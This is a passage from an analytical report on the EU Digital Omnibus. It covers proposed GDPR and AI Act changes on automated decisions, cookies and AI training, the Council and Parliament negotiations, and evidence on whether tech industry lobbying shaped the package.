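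Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call this a shift from a general prohibition to a system of authorisation, and warn about automated loan refusals and dismissals. They cite the case of a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, which had used ratings to assign orders and deactivate workers' accounts automatically. The Italian data protection authority fined the subsidiary €5 million in 2024.

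The new meaning of "necessary" matters more than the new order of the article, because the listed grounds would hardly change. At present, a bank that could have an employee decide on a loan will struggle to show that a fully automated decision is necessary. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could decide would no longer count against the bank. Customers would keep their right to contest the decision and have a person review it, but only afterwards. The trade union study included four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its systems flagged possible fraud. Turki reports that, for three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. Under the new wording, Uber could have argued that human involvement was not required.

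Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, defends the idea because it wants Article 22 to give people a right they can invoke, rather than ban automated decisions in advance, so that the article does not delay new digital services. The two groups acknowledge that insurers seem to have lobbied hardest for this change, but they expect technology companies to benefit too. Their claim that social media companies could fully automate content moderation goes too far, because the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints.

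In its first compromise text, the Council removed the change to the structure of Article 22, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) records. It is unclear whether any part of that change returned in October.

### Cookies

The cookie rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for anything that is not technically necessary. The Commission proposed to move it into a new GDPR Article 88a wherever personal data is involved, and to add exceptions, such as those for security and for counting a website's own visitors. Users would be able to refuse with one click, and a website could not ask again for six months. A separate Article 88b would have made websites respect a choice the user had set once in the browser.

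Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that this would replace a clear requirement of consent with a system of balancing and exceptions that companies could use to track people. They point to journalists' research on how data brokers' phone location data could be used to spy on people in Europe. That danger is real, but the exception they quote covers only aggregated visitor statistics that a website makes for its own use, so it would not allow anyone to sell data on a person's movements.

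The Commission wanted to reduce what it calls consent fatigue, and some critics of the omnibus agree on this point. Berjon opposes the changes on personal data, access and AI training but considers Articles 88a and 88b good simplification. The data protection authorities supported a limited number of new exceptions.

The Council rejected both the move and the browser signal, the one proposal that would have spared users most of the banners. It kept the idea of wider exceptions and wrote them into the ePrivacy Directive. They also cover audience measurement for media services and the measurement of advertising that relates only to the page being viewed. A website that receives a refusal would have to wait four months before asking again. Member states would have 24 months to put the changes into national law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects some banners to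 disappear but some tracking to become easier. LobbyControl's objection to the move has therefore succeeded, but much of its objection to the exceptions remains.

### The route through the Council

Most governments had not wanted to reopen the GDPR. A Council working document from November 2025 showed that they would consider only specific adjustments, according to Agence Europe's *General Data Protection Regulation European ministers discuss way forward*. On 20 February 2026, the Cypriot presidency circulated its first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which dropped the new definition of personal data and the change to Article 22. EDRi welcomed this but still wanted the Council to reject the omnibus entirely.

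In a second compromise, dated 15 April, the member states also turned against Article 88c. The next text, of 21 May, no longer contained the article, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reports new language in the same text suggesting that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, was therefore premature. The two accounts of the May text could both be correct if the presidency had moved the idea from the articles to the preamble.

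The governments were due to agree a position at the end of June but took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, as the Czech technology association AAVIT reported with approval. By September, a leaked draft from the Irish presidency again contained an article on AI training. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real personal data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The presidency added the reference to the right to object in a revised draft of 2 October.

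The Council of the EU announced its agreement on 21 October in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany supported AI training, but Rudl reports that it had wanted an impact assessment of the cookie changes and thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly. The Council's position also covers matters outside LobbyControl's five objections. Companies would have to report data breaches to the authorities only if the breaches were likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The data protection authorities had supported both changes.

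Duffy and Vranken call the October position a reversal of the Cypriot presidency's work. This is accurate for AI training and partly accurate for pseudonymised data, but not for the definition itself or the move of the cookie rules, which the Council continued to reject.

### Parliament

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees share the data omnibus, and their rapporteurs disagree about it. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, said at an event held by the European consumer organisation BEUC that there could be no compromises on data protection. The following day Aura Salla of the European People's Party, whose appointment LobbyControl had opposed, called for "a real deregulation agenda" and said that Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it allowed them to use data.

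They nevertheless produced a joint draft report, which the committees published on 25 June 2026. It largely preserved the safeguards on people's data rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members proposed more than 1,500 amendments to it. The advocacy group noyb graded over 1,000 of these by their effect on privacy in its *Ranking*. The European People's Party scored worst, and only the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores. The grades don't indicate which amendments will win a majority.

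In June, the civil liberties network Liberties was surprised that the Council was defending the GDPR while Parliament seemed more willing to weaken it. After the Council changed course on AI training, noyb described Parliament as the last institution that could prevent the new exceptions. The rapporteurs were still working through the amendments in October, and Parliament had not voted on a negotiating position by the end of November.

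## Does the evidence show that industry shaped the omnibus?

The evidence shows that the European Commission proposed much of what large technology companies had asked for, and that these companies had frequent access to the governments negotiating the package. It does not show that their lobbying caused the proposals. The German government's influence is better documented than Google's or Meta's, and some of the changes have other likely causes, such as a court ruling and late technical standards. The case for industry influence is strongest for two changes to the AI Act: dropping the registration of exempted systems, and letting more companies use sensitive data to look for bias.

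### The January comparison

For their January 2026 paper, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl chose eight changes from the Commission's package and set the new wording beside extracts from lobbying papers. Most of the extracts come from comments that companies and associations submitted when the Commission invited views on the package. Others come from the German lobby register or from documents that Corporate Europe Observatory published online, such as a letter from Dot Europe to the Danish government. The paper quotes Dot Europe and DigitalEurope, trade associations whose members include large American technology companies, as well as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI).

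The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of the paper, counts seven of the eight changes as close matches with the positions of large technology companies. The two groups do not grade the matches themselves. Read side by side, the texts vary a good deal:

| Commission proposal | Request quoted in the paper | Match |
|---|---|---|
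| Narrower definition of personal data | DigitalEurope: coded data is not personal if the recipient cannot reasonably re-identify people | Close |
| Limits on access requests | Google: allow refusal where a reply takes disproportionate effort | Loose |
| AI training under legitimate interest | CCIA, DigitalEurope: confirm or strengthen this legal ground | Close |
| Looser rules on automated decisions | Insurance Europe: treat Article 22 as a right, not a ban | Partial |
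| Cookie rule moved to the GDPR | Google, Microsoft: move the rule or add exceptions | Close |
| No registration of exempted AI systems | Dot Europe: the same; DigitalEurope: no registration at all | Very close to Dot Europe |
| High-risk rules delayed | CCIA, DigitalEurope: wait at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | Partial |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Google, ITI: extend the exception to all AI systems and general-purpose models | Very close |

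Automated decisions are the exception to the count of seven, because the two groups credit that change mainly to insurers. Insurers and banks had a motive, since the EU Court of Justice had restricted the use of automated credit scores in 2023. But even the insurers did not get the wording they had asked for, though the Commission's looser meaning of "necessary" helped them.

### A near match and a loose one

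The comparison on registration is the most persuasive in the paper. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems and the databases. Dot Europe made the narrower request that a provider with concrete reasons for finding no significant risk under Article 6(3) "should not be required to register its system" under Article 49. The Commission proposed the same change by deleting Article 49(2), and gave a similar reason. Because Dot Europe had named both the exemption and the article, coincidence is less likely than it would be with a general call for lighter rules. Still, an official looking for paperwork to cut could easily have chosen a duty to register systems considered low-risk. The paper contains no draft or message showing whether Dot Europe's request influenced the Commission.

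The comparison on access requests is much weaker. In a paper for the German government dated 16 August 2025, Google proposed an addition to Article 12(5) that would let a company refuse a request if answering it "would involve a disproportionate effort". The Commission's addition to the same sentence concerns the person's motives rather than the company's effort. It applies to people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

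If a driver asks a ride-hailing company for one month of trip records to use in a dispute over dismissal, and the records take ten minutes to compile, Google's wording gives the company no reason to refuse, but the Commission's might. If a customer asks an internet company for everything it has stored about her in 15 years, to check that the data is accurate, Google's wording could allow a refusal, while the Commission's clause on abuse would not. The preamble to the proposal is closer to Google's request. It says that companies should also treat "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive, as reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

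The two groups themselves write that the German government lobbied for this change in an October 2025 position paper, which they call influential. But they argue that technology companies were mainly responsible for the German position. Google's August paper shows that the company tried to influence the German government, but not that the government took the idea from Google, and the difference in wording makes that less likely.

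A larger problem is that the two groups looked for industry requests that resembled the Commission's text, but did not record how many requests the Commission ignored or how often others got what they wanted. If an association makes 40 requests and the Commission adopts seven, a list of only those seven will exaggerate the association's success. A stronger test would compare the success rates of technology companies, small firms, consumer groups and governments. Drafts showing that the Commission changed its text after a particular meeting would be better still.

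### Money and meetings

The two groups calculated that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, a third more than in 2023. TechCentral.ie, citing their research, reports an increase of 55 per cent since 2021. The trend seems to have continued. AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (June 2026) reports that technology, energy and chemicals companies were spending more than ever. The companies declare these sums themselves, and the sums cover lobbying on all EU laws, so they don't show how much money went into the omnibus or what it achieved.

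Some evidence that such lobbying can work comes from Google itself. The January paper quotes a court document in which the company said it had "been successful in slowing down and delaying" an earlier plan for stricter ePrivacy rules. That was a different law, and delaying a proposal is easier than getting the Commission to write a new one.

The figure that drew most attention was Meta's 38 meetings with far-right members of the European Parliament in the current term up to the paper's publication, compared with one in the whole previous term. The count covers three groups: the European Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. In the week of 8 December 2025, Meta met four of their members, and most of the entries for those meetings mention the omnibus. A few days after the Commission published the package, Google joined a dinner in Strasbourg hosted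 by six members of the French party Rassemblement National.

Meta's behaviour probably changed less than the contrast between 38 and one suggests. Far-right parties won more seats in 2024, and Parliament has only required all its members to publish their meetings with lobbyists since late 2023. Before then, the duty applied mainly to committee chairs and members handling a particular law. The paper also doesn't count Meta's meetings with other groups. And the Commission, not Parliament, wrote the proposals, so these meetings are better evidence of how Meta hoped to get the package adopted than of where it came from. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory similarly said in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* that the meetings increased largely because the far right already supported the Commission's plans.

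### The October research on national governments

In October 2026 Duffy and Vranken turned to the Council, in an article that begins with a previously unpublished email from March 2026. In it Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, told a Danish official he had heard that the Council, under the Cypriot presidency, was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and asked whether there was time to discuss it. The email shows that Meta was following closed negotiations in detail and could approach an official about them informally. It does not show what the official replied or whether Denmark changed its position. In its next draft, in April, the Council moved further from the industry's wishes by turning against the article on AI training.

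At a ceremony in late September 2025, German Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger praised OpenAI head Sam Altman for an "incredible vision" and said the government wanted to give AI the training data it needed, while respecting authors' rights. About a month later, the government sent the Commission its proposals for simplifying the GDPR. Schöneberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Chef Altman trifft Regierung* that technology companies met the German government more than 100 times, including five meetings with Altman.

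Germany's federal government confirmed the five meetings with OpenAI when it answered a parliamentary question from the Greens by listing its contacts with 11 technology companies from outside Europe (Bundesregierung, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive met Wildberger on 25 June 2025, Chancellor Friedrich Merz on 24 September, and both Wildberger and Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil on 25 September. The fifth meeting was a "follow-up" with Wildberger on 22 October, the day before the date on the German GDPR proposals.

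A government is unlikely to have rewritten a position paper overnight, although this timing looks suggestive. The earlier meetings could have mattered more, but the list describes them only as general exchanges, talks on digital policy or talks at the company's request, and no entry mentions data protection or the omnibus. Perhaps the most relevant entry before the German proposals is Google's meeting at the justice ministry about the regulation of digital technologies on 18 September 2025, a month after the company's paper on access requests.

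Altman and the German government also had other business to discuss. OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a joint project for public administration on the day Altman met Merz, according to osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns*. The Chancellery and the digital ministry told the news site T-Online that they generally do not disclose what such talks are about. The government told parliament that it keeps no minutes of them and that its list may be incomplete. This secrecy makes the charge equally hard to prove or dismiss.

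Germany's influence on the Commission is clearer. According to a position paper published by the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, the assessment accompanying the omnibus states that the German proposals fed into it. In comments to the Council dated 30 January 2026, Germany recalled having said that it was crucial to write the Court of Justice's recent ruling on coded data into the GDPR. But in the same comments it doubted that the Commission's definition of personal data reflected the ruling properly, and it wanted to exempt small firms, low-risk processing and some non-commercial activities from the GDPR where possible. These positions show that Germany was not simply passing on the demands of American companies. It later voted against the Council's position, though for reasons unrelated to AI training.

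Ireland had an obvious economic interest. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reports that two companies, understood to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40 per cent of the country's corporate tax in 2024. In July 2026, more than 50 academics asked Ireland to step aside from digital and tax files during its presidency. Pixel Envy's *U.S. Tech Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Against E.U. Regulations* quotes an Irish Times report on correspondence in which Meta urged the Irish government to lead a pushback against EU data protection law.

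The Irish presidency told The Brussels Times that it wanted to reduce burdens on business "while fully upholding data privacy and fundamental rights of citizens". It declined to say whether it was acting as an honest broker. Barry Colfer of the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin defended the presidency, saying that it took this role seriously and that its position was not unique. The later vote supports his second point, since only three governments voted against the final text. Ireland could write the drafts and choose which ideas to revive, as it did with AI training, but it needed a large majority of governments to agree.

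### Other explanations for the proposals

The Commission presents the omnibus as a way to make European companies more competitive. According to Rijo, it estimates that the package would save €5 billion by 2029. In the preamble to the data omnibus, the Commission calls trustworthy AI key to economic growth and says its amendments preserve "the same level of data protection". It does not appear to have replied directly to the January paper.

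Some of the eight changes also have specific explanations. The Court of Justice ruled on coded data two months before the Commission proposed the new definition. The standards for high-risk AI systems were late. The European Data Protection Board had already issued a non-binding opinion on using legitimate interest for AI training, and CCIA wanted the law to go beyond it. This does not rule out lobbying, because companies can also cite a ruling or a missing standard, and their arguments may have affected how far the Commission went.

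The changes to registration and bias detection are different because no ruling or missing standard required them. The Commission gave general reasons for them, such as reducing paperwork and discrimination, but its solutions were very close to those the industry had described. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is the best in the January paper.

If the official reasons for the omnibus are weak, outside pressure might also seem more likely, though a government can misjudge a policy without being influenced by lobbyists. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* finds it unclear whether the package would benefit European businesses at all, since other effects could outweigh the savings.

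Some European companies and business groups wanted looser rules, as American companies did. The joint statement that FEDMA published in June 2026 had 15 signatories, including start-up associations from Portugal, Germany and Denmark, the German retail federation and AI Sweden. The French AI company Mistral presented its own 22-point plan in Brussels. Some of the associations, such as Bitkom, also represent American companies, so European and American interests are not always easy to separate. The joint statement came seven months after the Commission's proposal, so it is evidence of support for the changes but doesn't show who first suggested them.

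The January paper also blames the US government, saying the Trump administration backed the industry's year-long campaign to delay the AI Act. If the Commission was responding partly to diplomatic pressure, company lobbying would explain less of the result, although the two may have reinforced each other.

### What industry did not get

Several requests quoted in the January paper went further than the Commission did. Meta wanted the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act, but the Commission proposed to delay only part of it. CCIA and DigitalEurope asked for at least 12 months between the completion of standards or guidance and the start of the high-risk rules, and the Commission offered six for stand-alone systems. Google wanted an exception to the cookie rule for limiting how often a person sees the same advertisement, but the Commission did not include one. The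 Commission also proposed the automatic browser signal for cookie choices, a measure the advertising industry opposed.

Business groups have complained throughout that the package does too little. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, calls it a step in the right direction that fails to make digital law less complex. DIHK still considers the GDPR unsuitable for small and medium-sized firms, and says the Commission left out urgent reforms on international data transfers and compensation claims. On the day of publication, an Irish business group told the public broadcaster RTÉ that the package could go further. In September 2026, industry associations wrote to the member states in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that "further simplification is still needed". Their requests included stronger protection of trade secrets and looser rules on data stored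 on users' devices.

These complaints rule out the strongest version of the charge, that industry in effect wrote the omnibus. They are weaker evidence against the claim that industry had substantial influence, since lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the Commission's deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far. That doesn't help the Commission much, because both can be true of a package that gives companies half of what they wanted.

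### Replies from the companies

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and five associations (CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe, ITI and Insurance Europe) to respond to the January paper. It lists no response from the three companies.

The Centre also sought replies to a separate report, which Corporate Europe Observatory published without LobbyControl in February 2026. It covers lobbying against the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on addictive features of social media. Apple, Snap, TikTok and six associations, including FEDMA and DigitalEurope, rejected its claims. Google, Meta and Dot Europe did not respond, and CCIA declined to comment. Most of those who answered had not been among the eight asked about the omnibus, so their denials don't address the January paper. DigitalEurope was the only respondent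 the Centre had asked about both reports. If an organisation commented on both, the Centre combined its comments into a single reply.
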